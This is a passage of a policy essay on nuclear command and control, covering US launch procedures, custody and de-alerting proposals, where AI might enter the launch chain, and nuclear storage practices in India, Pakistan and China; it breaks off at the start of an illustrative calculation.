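# AI in Nuclear Command and Control: Human Authorisation, Custody of Weapons and Delayed Activation

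## How a nuclear launch is authorised, and where delay and AI enter

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links through which a country's leaders learn of an attack, decide how to respond and send orders to their nuclear forces. Every nuclear-armed state has some version of it, and the American one is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 ground, space and airborne systems in the American version, all of which have to work at all times, including during and after an attack on the country.

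The designers of such a system face two demands that conflict. The weapons must always work when the right person orders their use, and they must never work otherwise. Feaver (1992), in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, examined this always/never dilemma in countries that had only recently acquired the weapons. American officials have a clumsier name for it, "assure/assure-against", which NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) traces to the mandate of a federal review of nuclear safeguards. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit in Washington.)

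Each lock or second signature that guards against a wrong launch can also block or delay a correct one. Engineers face the same conflict when designing the weapon itself. The Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters separates reliability, the probability that a weapon performs as designed, from safety, which concerns how things fail and means preventing a detonation "under all circumstances except when directed by the President". *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds a third requirement, civilian control, and treats the three as a trilemma. Giving an officer standing permission to fire makes it more likely that weapons will be launched when they should be, but it weakens both civilian control and the protection against a wrong launch.

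### A US launch decision, step by step

According to the Congressional Research Service, a long-range missile fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that. This limits the time for any US response before the warheads land.

Most of the public figures for the separate steps come from Bruce Blair, particularly from *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018). Princeton Alumni Weekly describes him as a former launch-control officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, who later wrote a highly classified analysis of the command system for a congressional office. He also co-founded Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and he used the same article to argue for scrapping the silo-based missiles. His figures are therefore an informed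 advocate's estimates, not an official schedule, and several describe the most hurried case.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect a missile launch by the heat of the rocket plumes, and ground radars later pick up the missiles. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that American practice requires warning from more than one independent source to reduce false positives.

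*Assessment.* Early-warning crews at two Air Force bases have three minutes from the first reports to give a preliminary judgement on whether North America is under attack. Blair writes that they have to check some event every day, often a civilian or military missile launch.

*Conference.* If the reports still look serious, officers convene a series of secure calls. According to Hays, participants assess the warning data on the first call, discuss the response as well on the second (the missile attack conference), and oversee the sending of orders on the last. The president, the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, are all meant to take part. Blair reports that in exercises and real incidents over the decade before he wrote, key advisers were often not notified in time, and on some occasions the president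 and the head of Strategic Command had only each other to talk to.

*Briefing and choice.* The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the options and their consequences, in some high-threat situations in as little as 30 seconds. The president may then have six minutes or less to deliberate. The Congressional Research Service, citing unnamed analysts, puts it at less than ten. The options are in the satchel, or "football", that a military aide carries near the president at all times. Public accounts of its contents differ. Hays lists secure communication devices among them, while Blair writes that it holds none. Forces can carry out an option from the prepared list within minutes, but a newly devised one could take hours or days, so a president in a hurry chooses from options that other people wrote in advance.

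*Authentication.* Staff in the Pentagon's war room, who have been listening to the call, ask the president to prove his identity with a code from a card known as the "biscuit". This takes a few seconds.

*Transmission.* The war room formats the order and sends it directly to the crews over several channels at once. Blair estimates that this takes a couple of minutes. The message, which is shorter than a tweet, tells the crews which plan to carry out and when to begin. It also contains codes that unlock the weapons and let the crews check that the order is genuine.

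*Action by the crews.* Minuteman crews need a little over a minute for their checklist, and up to 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines would need about 15 minutes. Blair adds that a boat that received an order with no earlier rise in alert would surface to confirm it, but Hays writes that the boats do not surface to receive orders because that would reveal their position.

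Blair's fastest figures (three minutes, half a minute, six minutes and five minutes) add up to fourteen and a half minutes. That is about half the flight time of a missile from Russia and nearly all the flight time of one from a nearby submarine. A missile from Russia would leave about fifteen minutes, but not all of that is spare, because Blair gives no figure for getting people onto the call, and the missiles launched in response have to be clear of their silos before the incoming warheads arrive.

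According to Blair, Strategic Command now tries to give the president extra minutes by activating the procedure before anyone has confirmed an attack, sometimes before a missile has been launched. Starting this early means the president has less evidence to go on.

### Launching on warning, or after impact

This haste mainly serves launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands. The alternative is retaliation after impact, in which the leadership waits until the attack has arrived before deciding whether and how to respond. A third term, "launch under attack", causes confusion because sources define it differently. Hays uses it for a launch after the first detonations on American or allied soil. The Congressional Research Service uses it for a launch before most of the warheads have gone off, and others use it for a launch before any have.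 The important distinction for the dispute over delay is whether the decision comes before or after physical proof of a nuclear explosion.

The US government deliberately leaves unclear which of these it would do. Hays writes that American plans contain elements of each, and that Washington believes the ambiguity discourages a surprise attack. Blair thought that practice leaned heavily towards launch on warning. He cites General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who held that policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave, while the military built procedures that pushed the president towards launching before it landed. Two years later, in *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) argued for removing launch on warning from the president's options and building a command system that could survive an attack and direct the retaliation.

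### One person at the top, two everywhere else

In the United States, only the president has the authority to use nuclear weapons. He can ask for advice, but he needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him, according to the Congressional Research Service. NTI's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* notes that no statute limits this power. The defense secretary does not have to confirm the order, though many people believe he does. Blair traces the mistake to an old official term, "national command authorities", which covered both the president and the secretary, and to a 1986 law that runs the chain of command through the secretary unless the president directs otherwise.

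Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but it is doubtful how much this would delay a launch. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to refusal. Blair argued that because the order goes straight from the Pentagon to the crews, senior commanders receive it at the same time as the crews, and a message countermanding it would almost certainly arrive too late.

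The two-person rule forbids any single person "other than the president", in Blair's wording, to have access to a nuclear weapon or control over it. A launch therefore needs at least two people below the president who each check the order and act on it. The rule is meant to stop a lone officer who is disturbed, bribed or mistaken.

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock on a weapon that keeps anyone from arming or launching it without the right code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) lists such locks among the measures that allow authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. It includes "delay" because a thief with enough time and skill might get round a lock. American weapons in Europe had locks of this general kind in the 1960s, after a dispute over who really held those weapons. Blair dates them to 1970 for the strategic bombers, 1977 for the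 silo-based missiles and 1997 for the submarines. The military command centres, not the president, hold the unlocking codes, and the card he carries only proves who he is.

The code on the card shows the war room that the speaker is the president. The codes in the message show the crew that the order came from a command centre that holds those codes, so the crew assumes the president gave it. No later step tests whether the president had good reasons or understood what he was told. That has to be judged during the conference, which may have lasted a few minutes and involved two people.

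### Authorisation, custody and activation

The readiness of a country's nuclear weapons has at least three parts, authorisation, custody and activation, and a state can be quick at one and slow at another. Authorisation is the decision by someone with legal authority that the weapons may be used. Custody is physical possession of a warhead and control over access to it. Activation covers the steps that turn a stored or locked weapon into one that can be fired: moving it, joining it to its missile and unlocking it.

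The president could authorise a nuclear strike by American bombers in the same few minutes as any other nuclear strike, but the bombers carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime. Blair estimates that loading them from local bunkers would take 12 to 24 hours. The flight would then take about eight hours.

South Africa, which had six nuclear weapons before it gave them up, built delay into their custody. According to Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, it kept the arsenal disassembled, and political, military and scientific representatives all had to take part in assembling a weapon. Even if the head of government had decided immediately, no weapon would have been ready to fire until it was assembled.

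On British submarines, authorisation may be the slow step. The crew has custody of the missiles on patrol and, according to Narang, has everything on board that it needs for a launch, but it waits for the prime minister's decision. If London has been destroyed, that wait may be long, so each prime minister writes the captains a letter of last resort with instructions in case all communication has failed.

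### Who can fire if the centre falls silent

Every nuclear state has to decide, as Britain does with its letters, what happens to its weapons if an attack kills the leadership or cuts its links to the forces. Under assertive control, only the central leadership can fire the weapons, and any cut off from it stay unusable, so the force "fails safe". This favours "never", the aim of preventing unauthorised use. Under delegative control, commanders lower down can fire without the leadership, so the force "fails deadly". This favours "always", the aim of ensuring that the weapons can be used when needed.

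Both the authority to use nuclear weapons and the physical ability to use them can pass down the chain of command. Governments call it predelegation when they give commanders permission in advance to use the weapons in stated circumstances. Blair writes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this extensively, and the practice was rolled back at the end of the Cold War. A crew may also be able to fire without being authorised to, and Narang defines delegation by this physical ability, regardless of who has the authority.

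On that definition, he argues, the two labels mislead if one treats them as fixed types. Every state hands over the ability to fire at some point, or its weapons would be useless, but states differ in when they do it. The United States in the Cold War, Britain and probably France did so in peacetime because they trusted their procedures and personnel. China appears to wait until very late, perhaps until after it has absorbed a nuclear strike. He tentatively places Pakistan and North Korea in between. In peacetime, Pakistan stores its weapons in separate parts under tight central control. If India mobilised, however, Pakistan would probably assemble its short-range weapons and move them towards the front. After that, little might physically prevent the units holding them from firing, even though the order would still nominally have to come from the top.

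Narang relied on open sources in 2019, and the arrangements he described are secret and may have changed since. But his point about timing affects the whole argument about delay, because a posture that looks slow and safe in peacetime can become fast and loosely controlled within the first days of a crisis, with the weapons in the hands of soldiers who have seldom handled them.

### Where software sits in the sequence

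Military writers describe the human role in automated weapons as in, on or out of the "loop". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the definition the Defense Department adopted in 2012, under which a person is in the loop when the system requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A person on the loop can stop the system, which otherwise goes ahead. When the person is out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets without supervision. The usual example of a step toward taking people out of the loop is Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating if the leadership had been destroyed.

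The definition of a human "in the loop" was written for weapons that select targets, and it fits the launch sequence awkwardly. A president who chooses an option and reads out his code is in the loop even if software had already detected the attack, judged it genuine, written the briefing and ranked the options. Governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, some in broader terms than others, but the Arms Control Association finds no agreed guidelines on how AI tools may be used in nuclear operations.

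The kind of software also matters. Fixed-rule automation follows rules written by a programmer, such as sounding an alarm when a signal crosses a set threshold. It has been part of nuclear warning from the start. Hays describes radar networks of the 1950s that automatically filtered out clutter, and satellites of the 1970s that matched infrared signatures to identify missile plumes. Such a system can be badly wrong, but an engineer can usually find the faulty rule or component afterwards.

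In machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and the system adjusts itself until it sorts them correctly. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it may be hard to state. Such a system can recognise patterns better than hand-written rules can, provided the examples resemble the cases it will face in use. There are no real examples of a large nuclear attack, so the training data has to come from tests, exercises and simulations.

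A language model is a machine-learning system trained on enormous amounts of text that produces text in reply. It can summarise a hundred intelligence reports or argue for a course of action. Its prose is easy to follow, and a reader under pressure may find it persuasive whether or not it is right.

The table marks where each could enter. The times come from Blair. The machine-learning entries are mostly based on possibilities that Hays discusses. The language-model entries are inferences from what such models do elsewhere, and no government is known to have adopted language models for this purpose.

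| Step | Approximate time | Fixed rules | Machine learning | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Starts the clock | Filtering radar clutter, matching missile plumes | Telling launches from debris or reflected sunlight | Little evident use |
| Assessment | 3 minutes | Alarm thresholds | Combining data from many sensors | Summarising intelligence reports |
| Conference and briefing | Briefing from 30 seconds; convening time unknown | Alerting participants | Modelling how an adversary might react | Drafting the briefing, answering questions |
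| Choice of option | 6 minutes or less | Retrieving prepared plans | Simulating and ranking options | Proposing options and arguing for them |
| Authentication | Seconds | Matching codes | Spotting signs of a forged order | Little evident use |
| Transmission | About 2 minutes | Formatting the message | Rerouting around jamming or cyberattack | Little evident use |
| Action by silo crews | A little over 1 minute for the checklist | Coded locks | Monitoring the state of the weapons | Little evident use |

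Hays reports that the United States has made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of this chain. Strategic Command does intend to use AI near those points. Its commander told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with people retaining authority. The entries near the top of the table are the most likely to arrive first, and they already raise a problem. The present warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, and Hays suggests that their signal alone might be enough to wake the president. The newer networks use many cheaper satellites that lack this certification. If software combines data from both into a single estimate, somebody has to decide how much weight to give the uncertified data, and the people on the conference call will have no time to ask how it was weighted.

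In the lower rows, AI conflicts with the purpose of the safeguards. Hays describes PALs as friction that their designers added deliberately to leave room for a last human check. Software that made unlocking faster would leave less room for that check.

A slower launch procedure gives people time to discover that a warning was false, though defenders of prompt launch reply that a president who can fire quickly is still free to wait. Delay may also lead a government that fears losing its weapons to assemble and disperse them early. In *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, Arceneaux (2023) argues that states whose lower-level commanders gain the ability to fire early in a crisis run a greater risk of unintended nuclear use.

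Hays thinks well-designed AI software could make the warning clearer and so leave more of the half hour for more people to talk. It could also fill the six minutes with conclusions the president cannot check. He would still read out the code himself, and the crews would still receive a valid order, but it would be harder to say whether he had decided anything.

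## The case for slow and separated custody

Supporters of slow custody argue that waiting during a real attack is a smaller mistake than launching on a false alarm, as long as enough weapons and commanders survive to retaliate. A president who waits loses weapons, and perhaps his life, but his country can still fire whatever survives. Launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war, and nobody can call the missiles back. Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997), in *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, add that neither American nor Russian missiles can receive an order to destroy themselves in flight. Much of the dispute with defenders of prompt launch is about whether enough weapons and commanders would survive.

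Waiting also improves the evidence. If missiles are on the way, more radars will detect them, and their impact will eventually confirm the attack. If a satellite has mistaken sunlight for a rocket plume, later readings should not confirm the warning. With hours to decide, leaders could also reach advisers who missed the first call, and telephone the other government to ask what it was doing.

A standing force risks a false alarm every year, so even a small yearly risk adds up. Science for Peace, a Canadian peace organisation, supposes a one per cent chance in any year that one of the threat conferences ends in a wrong conclusion. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 per cent. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent, the 30-year risk would be about 3 per cent. Nobody knows the true yearly risk, and it presumably rises in a crisis, so these numbers only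 illustrate why a modest reduction might be worth some trouble.

A force that can launch within minutes also looks threatening to the other side. To launch on warning and still hit the enemy's military targets, a country must be able to destroy thousands of them across a continent very quickly. Blair and colleagues call this "virtually identical in scope to mounting a first strike". They thought the Russian General Staff kept its forces ready to launch because it feared that only tens of its missiles could respond after an American attack. If American crews needed a day to prepare their missiles, a surprise attack would be much harder to arrange and Moscow would have less reason to plan for a quick launch.

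Separated custody also guards against people inside the system. According to the same article, for three days during the coup attempt of August 1991, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch Soviet weapons. Someone who holds the codes for a ready missile needs little else to launch it. If a separate institution holds the warhead, plotters must win its cooperation or take the storage site by force before they can use the codes.

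### Ways of building in delay

The proposals slow different parts of the process. The table's times for silos, submarines and trucks come from Blair and colleagues, though they give no figure for the safety pins. The other times are rough inferences from how each arrangement works.

| Measure | What it slows | Rough delay | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety pins in silo missiles | Activation | Long enough for a crew to enter every silo | Launch on a false warning, or by a rogue crew |
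| Warheads stored apart from silo missiles | Custody and activation | Weeks | The same, and seizure of a complete weapon |
| Submarines at low readiness | Activation | 18 to 24 hours | Hasty or unauthorised launch at sea |
| Disabled truck launchers | Activation | A few hours or more | Launch on a false warning |
| Custody split between institutions | Custody | As long as the slower institution takes | Action by one faction |
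| Dual key | Authorisation or activation | Seconds if both key-holders are present and agree, no limit if they do not | One state or officer acting alone |
| A second official who certifies the order | Authorisation | Minutes, if the official answers | A rash or forged order |
| Retaliation only after impact | Authorisation | The rest of the missile's flight, up to about 30 minutes | Launch on a false warning |

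The first four rows are forms of de-alerting, which means changing equipment or procedures so that a launch takes longer to prepare. The mildest is a pin that holds open the switch for igniting the rocket engines. Maintenance crews would have to enter each silo, pull the pin by hand and close the switch before anyone could fire the missile remotely. Nunn and Blair (1997), in *From Nuclear Deterrence to Mutual Safety*, suggested taking the guidance units out of the MX, an American missile with ten warheads, and storing them inside the silos. They would also have put heavy objects on the silo lids and removed the explosive charges that blow the lids off before a launch. (Sam Nunn was a former senator.)

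Both articles attach little importance to the 1994 agreement in which Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin promised to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries, because a missile commander can reload the target coordinates within seconds. Blair and colleagues add that a Russian missile launched without coordinates would automatically revert to its wartime target.

At sea, the change would have been mostly procedural. About half of the American submarines on patrol in 1997 were travelling to their launch stations in a state of "modified alert". Their crews needed about 18 hours for jobs such as removing the flood plates from the launch tubes. Blair and colleagues proposed keeping most submarines in that state and eventually lengthening the delay to a day. American crews could also remove the missiles' guidance systems, but Russian crews could not, because they cannot reach their missiles from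 inside the submarine.

These steps would have left the United States with up to 576 warheads on six submarines that nobody could find. Russia would have had between 137 and 418 warheads out of reach on two submarines and a few hidden trucks, plus about 2,700 in some 340 silos that an attacker would have to hit individually. The authors thought this ample for deterrence. The arrangement is plainly more comfortable for the American side, and a Russian planner could object that the lower figure depends on two submarines staying hidden.

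De-alerting has a precedent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the strategic bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles and the missiles on ten submarines. Gorbachev responded a week later by deactivating more than 500 land-based missiles and six submarines. The American steps took only a few days, and neither leader waited for a treaty. This shows that de-alerting can be quick and reciprocal between two governments whose relations are already improving. It is weaker evidence that a government would de-alert, or keep its weapons off alert, when relations are poor.

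The 1997 plan relied on the inspections that an arms treaty, START I, then permitted. Inspectors could check that a missile had no warhead, satellite images could be used to count submarines in port, and electronic seals might one day detect whether a crew had put a part back. Much of that basis for verification is gone. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, according to Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Satellite images can still show crews taking warheads out of silos, but not a pin in a switch, so the steps that are easiest to reverse are the hardest to verify. Defenders of prompt readiness also argue that, in a crisis, two de-alerted states might race to undo the steps.

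The idea has nevertheless outlasted the treaties. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) made the case again while the two countries still kept many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes.

Blair and colleagues ultimately wanted to separate most warheads from their missiles. South Africa had gone further by keeping the bombs themselves in parts. Splitting custody of the pieces between institutions suits states that lack advanced coded locks. Narang (2020) notes that regional powers can also slow unauthorised use with simpler locks or rules that require several people to be present.

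With a dual key, unlike separate storage, the weapon may be complete and ready. The Thor missiles that the United States based in Britain around 1960 required a British officer's key for the launch and an American officer's key for the warhead. This guarded against one ally starting a nuclear war without the other, but it added very little delay when the governments agreed, because two officers in the same room could turn their keys almost at once.

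### A second official

None of the physical measures affects the president's sole authority to give the order. Blair writes that the American command system exists to "speedily enable, not block" a strike that a president orders. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, said he would tell a president he was not ready to proceed with an order of doubtful legality. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he did not know.

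Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed an answer a few days later. Richard Betts is a political scientist and Matthew Waxman a law professor, both at Columbia University. Under their plan, the defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy for the task. The rule would cover only the first use of nuclear weapons. It would not apply during an enemy attack, so they argue that it would not dangerously slow a response.

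Betts and Waxman wanted to prevent two opposite failures. A president might order a strike without consulting anyone, and the officers might obey. Or he might have good reasons for an order that looked irrational to the officers, and they might refuse. Two certificates would make the first case less likely, and would give officers in the second case grounds to trust the order. Betts and Waxman also considered the risk of a forged order, from hackers or from the aide who carries the nuclear football.

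The exemption for enemy attack has a weakness that they do not discuss. A false warning looks like an enemy attack, and a president who believed it would need no certificate. Their rule would restrain a president who wanted to start a nuclear war, but not one who thought an enemy had just started one. Blair treated these as separate faults in the American procedure: a president could order first use "without apparent cause" or be hurried into retaliation.

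The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020) proposes that the Pentagon's war room send a launch order only after two other high officials confirm it. The group prefers officials next in the line of succession, such as the vice president and the Speaker of the House. Unlike a defense secretary or an attorney general, these two hold elected office and cannot be dismissed by the president for refusing to sign. On speed, the group's *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* argues that if the government can find a successor and transfer launch authority within minutes of a president's death, as it claims, it can find the same person to confirm an order. That seems fair if the existing arrangements work as well as the government believes, but Blair's reports of advisers who missed the calls in exercises give some reason for doubt.

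The two proposals also differ on who could adopt such a rule. Betts and Waxman would prefer the executive to do it but think Congress could require it, despite constitutional objections. The Union of Concerned Scientists holds that Congress can only encourage the change. Some members of Congress wanted a much stronger check. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, which argues against such limits, describes bills that would forbid a nuclear first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised nuclear use. Debating a declaration of war could take days. None of these plans would give the officers a veto. Blair wanted major changes but still thought it a virtue of the present system that the launch decision is kept out of military hands.

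### Waiting for impact

A government can also leave its weapons as they are and commit to retaliating only after impact. Science for Peace argues that a state can adopt this policy alone and without verification. The policy is meant to protect the country from its own mistaken launch, whatever its rival does.

The objection to slow custody is that the weapons or the leaders may not survive an attack. Blair and colleagues thought the survival of American weapons was a poor reason to hurry, since the country already had thousands of warheads securely at sea. They wrote that the United States stayed ready to launch quickly because its silos and command system, including the political leaders in Washington, were vulnerable. If so, the remedy is to protect the people and the communication links, as Blair's later work argued. Waiting would have risked much more of Russia's force than of America's,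 because in 1997 Russia typically had two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and left most of its mobile missiles parked in garages.

A promise to wait does little to reassure a rival, because leaders can drop it in a moment and no satellite can check whether they have. Storing warheads apart from missiles can reassure a rival more, because it is slower to reverse and easier to see.

A pledge of no first use is not equivalent to slow and separated custody. A state that launches on warning can claim that the enemy fired first, and may sincerely believe it. The pledge forbids the state to start a nuclear war but does not specify how much proof its leaders need that one has begun.

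### Storage in India, Pakistan and China

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that the world's military stockpiles held about 9,745 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and the rest, more than half, were in central storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Slow custody is therefore already common, though Russia and the United States also keep many warheads ready for rapid launch.

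India's official position, stated by its cabinet in January 2003, is that it will not use nuclear weapons first, except in response to a major chemical or biological attack, and that only civilian political leaders can authorise their use. The statement does not describe where the warheads are. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a SIPRI study (Saalman 2026), finds that India has released little official information about its nuclear command structure.

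Outside analysts long believed that India kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. In 2026 SIPRI for the first time listed 12 of India's about 190 warheads as deployed. Outlook Business' *India's Nuclear Arsenal Expands, 12 Warheads Deployed for First Time* (2026) reads this as a possible break with that practice. The evidence is less certain than the headlines suggest. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* notes that SIPRI wrote "may now occasionally deploy".

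The reasons for a shift are fairly clear. Dawn, reporting on the previous year's SIPRI yearbook, describes new Indian missiles that travel in sealed canisters with the warhead already attached, and patrols by missile submarines. The submarines complicate the case for delay, because a hidden submarine is the weapon that best allows a leader to wait for impact before responding, but it cannot store its warheads separately while at sea.

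Nearly all public information about Pakistan's nuclear custody is outside estimate. SIPRI's 2025 yearbook, again according to Dawn, counted all 170 Pakistani warheads as stored. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, use commercial satellite images of army garrisons and air bases to identify what appear to be newer launchers and facilities that "might be related" to the nuclear forces. Such images can show a launcher or a bunker, but not who controls access or how long a unit would need to assemble a weapon. Narang's account, in which Pakistan brings weapon components together as a crisis grows, is an informed reading of the country's incentives, but nobody outside Pakistan can confirm it in detail.

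China publishes more about principles than about operations. Government white papers from May and November 2025 repeat the pledge of no first use and say that China keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. Saalman reports that the November paper also describes efforts to build up "strategic early warning" and "rapid response". These capabilities would be less useful to a country that planned only to absorb an attack and retaliate later, though neither phrase commits China to launching on warning.

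Saalman cites a 2024 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research body, according to which China's top military command would probably send orders directly to the launch units in a nuclear campaign, bypassing the regional commanders. That would keep authorisation central and speed up transmission. SIPRI thinks that China, like India, may now occasionally mount a small number of warheads on missiles in peacetime. If that is right, two of the three Asian states usually cited as examples of slow custody have begun to move away from it, at least for part of their forces.

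### Small arsenals and unassembled bombs

Jordan Seng argued in "Less Is More" (1997) that minor nuclear states have advantages over the superpowers in controlling their weapons. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, cites him among the "optimists", scholars who expect nuclear weapons to make new owners cautious. Warheads are small, so a state with only a few can protect them by moving or hiding them. An enemy that isn't certain of finding them all would not dare attack, because a single surviving warhead could destroy a city. The state therefore doesn't need to launch quickly, so it doesn't need to give many officers the ability to fire. A leader with a dozen weapons can also choose and watch the few people who look after them.

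If this is right, the older nuclear powers should copy the new ones, which is the opposite of the usual advice. But Knopf also sets out the pessimists' reply. Scott Sagan expects military organisations to neglect both the survival of their weapons and the safeguards against accidents, whatever the national interest requires. Knopf himself doubts that a force able to survive an attack would always deter one. The advantage Seng describes also depends on the arsenal staying small. India's stockpile grew from an estimated 172 warheads in 2024 to about 190 in 2026, and a larger force on more kinds of launcher needs more custodians.

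George Perkovich proposed a longer delay for South Asia. In a 1993 article, summarised in Down To Earth's *Safe deterrent* (1993), he noted the CIA's view that neither India nor Pakistan kept assembled or deployed bombs, and suggested that they negotiate a verifiable settlement on that basis. Under this "non-weaponised deterrence", each would deter the other by being able to build weapons quickly. Because no weapons would be assembled, a false alarm could not cause a nuclear launch and no officer could fire one on his own.

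Perkovich and Seng both wanted small and slow arsenals, but their proposals conflict over how much a rival should know. Perkovich's settlement would work only if each side could check that the other had assembled no weapons. Seng's small force is safe because the rival does not know where it is. A state that lets inspectors in to prove its restraint may therefore reveal the location of its weapons to a potential attacker.

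After India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a settlement that depended on neither having weapons ready was no longer available, but the aim of slowing any move towards nuclear use remained. In *India-Pakistan Nuclear Dynamics*, Sood (2021), a former Indian diplomat, still looks for steps the two countries could take, alone or together, to "lengthen the nuclear fuse".

### Neglect and theft

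A warhead on a lorry is easier to steal than one on top of a missile in a silo, and soldiers who seldom handle live weapons may handle them badly. Supporters of delay can partly answer these objections, because many of their measures, such as inserting pins, removing batteries and leaving submarines unprepared to launch, do not move warheads. In the 1990s, Russian experts said that their country had too few suitable storage sites for large numbers of warheads. They were looking instead at ways to disable missiles in their silos, such as immobilising the lids or replacing the nose cones with flat covers that would shelter the warheads but keep the missiles from flying.

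High alert does not prevent neglect. The Russian forces that Blair and colleagues described in 1997 were ready to launch within minutes, but they were decaying because of lack of money and poor morale. Power companies cut off nuclear installations that had not paid their bills. Thieves looking for copper targeted communications cables at nuclear weapons centres, disrupting operations seven times in the autumn of 1996. Some control equipment switched into combat mode for no apparent reason, a fault that is more alarming when the missile is ready to fire.

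Separation also limits theft, since a thief may get only a part that is useless without the rest, and a coded lock gives the guards time to find him. But this argument is weakest for a country whose war plan requires the parts to travel. If Pakistan brings its components together and sends them towards the front as a crisis worsens, the most dangerous journeys will take place when roads are crowded and guards are distracted. Keeping the parts on one base under different custodians would shorten the trip, but it would also shorten the delay, and an attacker would need to hit fewer places.

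## The case for prompt and clear readiness

Defenders of prompt readiness argue that slow custody makes a mistaken launch less likely in peacetime but an attack more likely in a crisis. Nobody can fire a stored warhead by mistake, but one bomb could destroy many of them. A government that has to bring its weapons out before using them must also do so while its rival is watching most closely.

Storing warheads apart from their missiles would concentrate them in fewer targets. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, quotes Vladimir Belous, a Russian analyst who opposed the idea. Belous calculated in the 1990s that if the army took about 3,600 warheads off the missiles of its 19 divisions and stored them nearby, each depot would hold 180 to 200. An attacker would have to destroy 19 depots instead of hundreds of separate silos.

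In a study finished in 1998, Thomas Karas of Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, judged that warheads at a known site would probably be vulnerable to a small nuclear attack or a large conventional one. A very deep shelter might protect them, but building one would have been very expensive. Without it, a few Russian warheads could probably have stopped the United States from ever rearming its silo missiles. Keeping the warheads in empty silos would leave them about as safe as before. Driving them around would make them harder to find but create some risk of theft.

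### Mutual alarm

*Arms and Influence* (1966), by the economist Thomas Schelling, is the classic account of how such weaknesses can start a war. Isegoria's blog post *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints long extracts. Schelling's main example is the mobilisation of 1914. The continental armies relied on reservists and railway timetables, and stopping the trains once they were moving was hard and dangerous. Countries took the same steps to prepare for defence as for attack, so their neighbours could not tell which they intended. Russia had no safe choice, because full mobilisation would threaten Germany. Mobilising against Austria alone would not, but Russia could not convert a partial mobilisation into a full one, and Germany might attack in the meantime.

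A state that assembles its warheads in a crisis has a similar problem. Lorries moving warheads from a depot to safety look the same from above as lorries taking them to the launchers.

Schelling also worried about preparations that nobody can sustain. Early missiles needed fuelling before launch, and a crew could not keep a fuelled missile ready indefinitely. After a while it would be less ready than if they had never fuelled it, so the leaders had to choose between firing it and accepting a period of weakness. Bombers that took off on a warning and were recalled came back short of fuel, with tired crews. A country could face a similar problem if it sent its warheads out on the roads and found that it could guard them there for only a few days.

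Fear of attack on one side also increases fear on the other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether this could push two rational players toward war even if both understood their situation. One might attack because it feared that the other, equally afraid, was about to attack, and a small initial chance of war could grow as each took the other's fear into account.

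Unclear custody adds to the alarm, because a rival that does not know who holds the weapons has more people to fear. Karas thought that a country hit by an unauthorised launch would be more likely in a crisis to assume the enemy government had ordered it, and to retaliate quickly. Low alert would not remove this danger because, as he pointed out, central commanders might lose track of weapons they had taken off alert while local officers could still prepare them for launch. In July 1998 Alexander Lebed, the governor of the Krasnoyarsk region, offered, half in jest, to feed an unpaid missile unit there if his province could become a nuclear power.

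### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows how much depends on whether the rival's weapons can be found. Suppose a leader scores each outcome by how bad it is for his country. Peace scores 0 and being struck first scores 100. Striking first while the rival is still activating its weapons scores 40, because a few of those weapons would survive and the rival would use them to hit back. Let *p* be the chance that the rival will attack if the leader waits.

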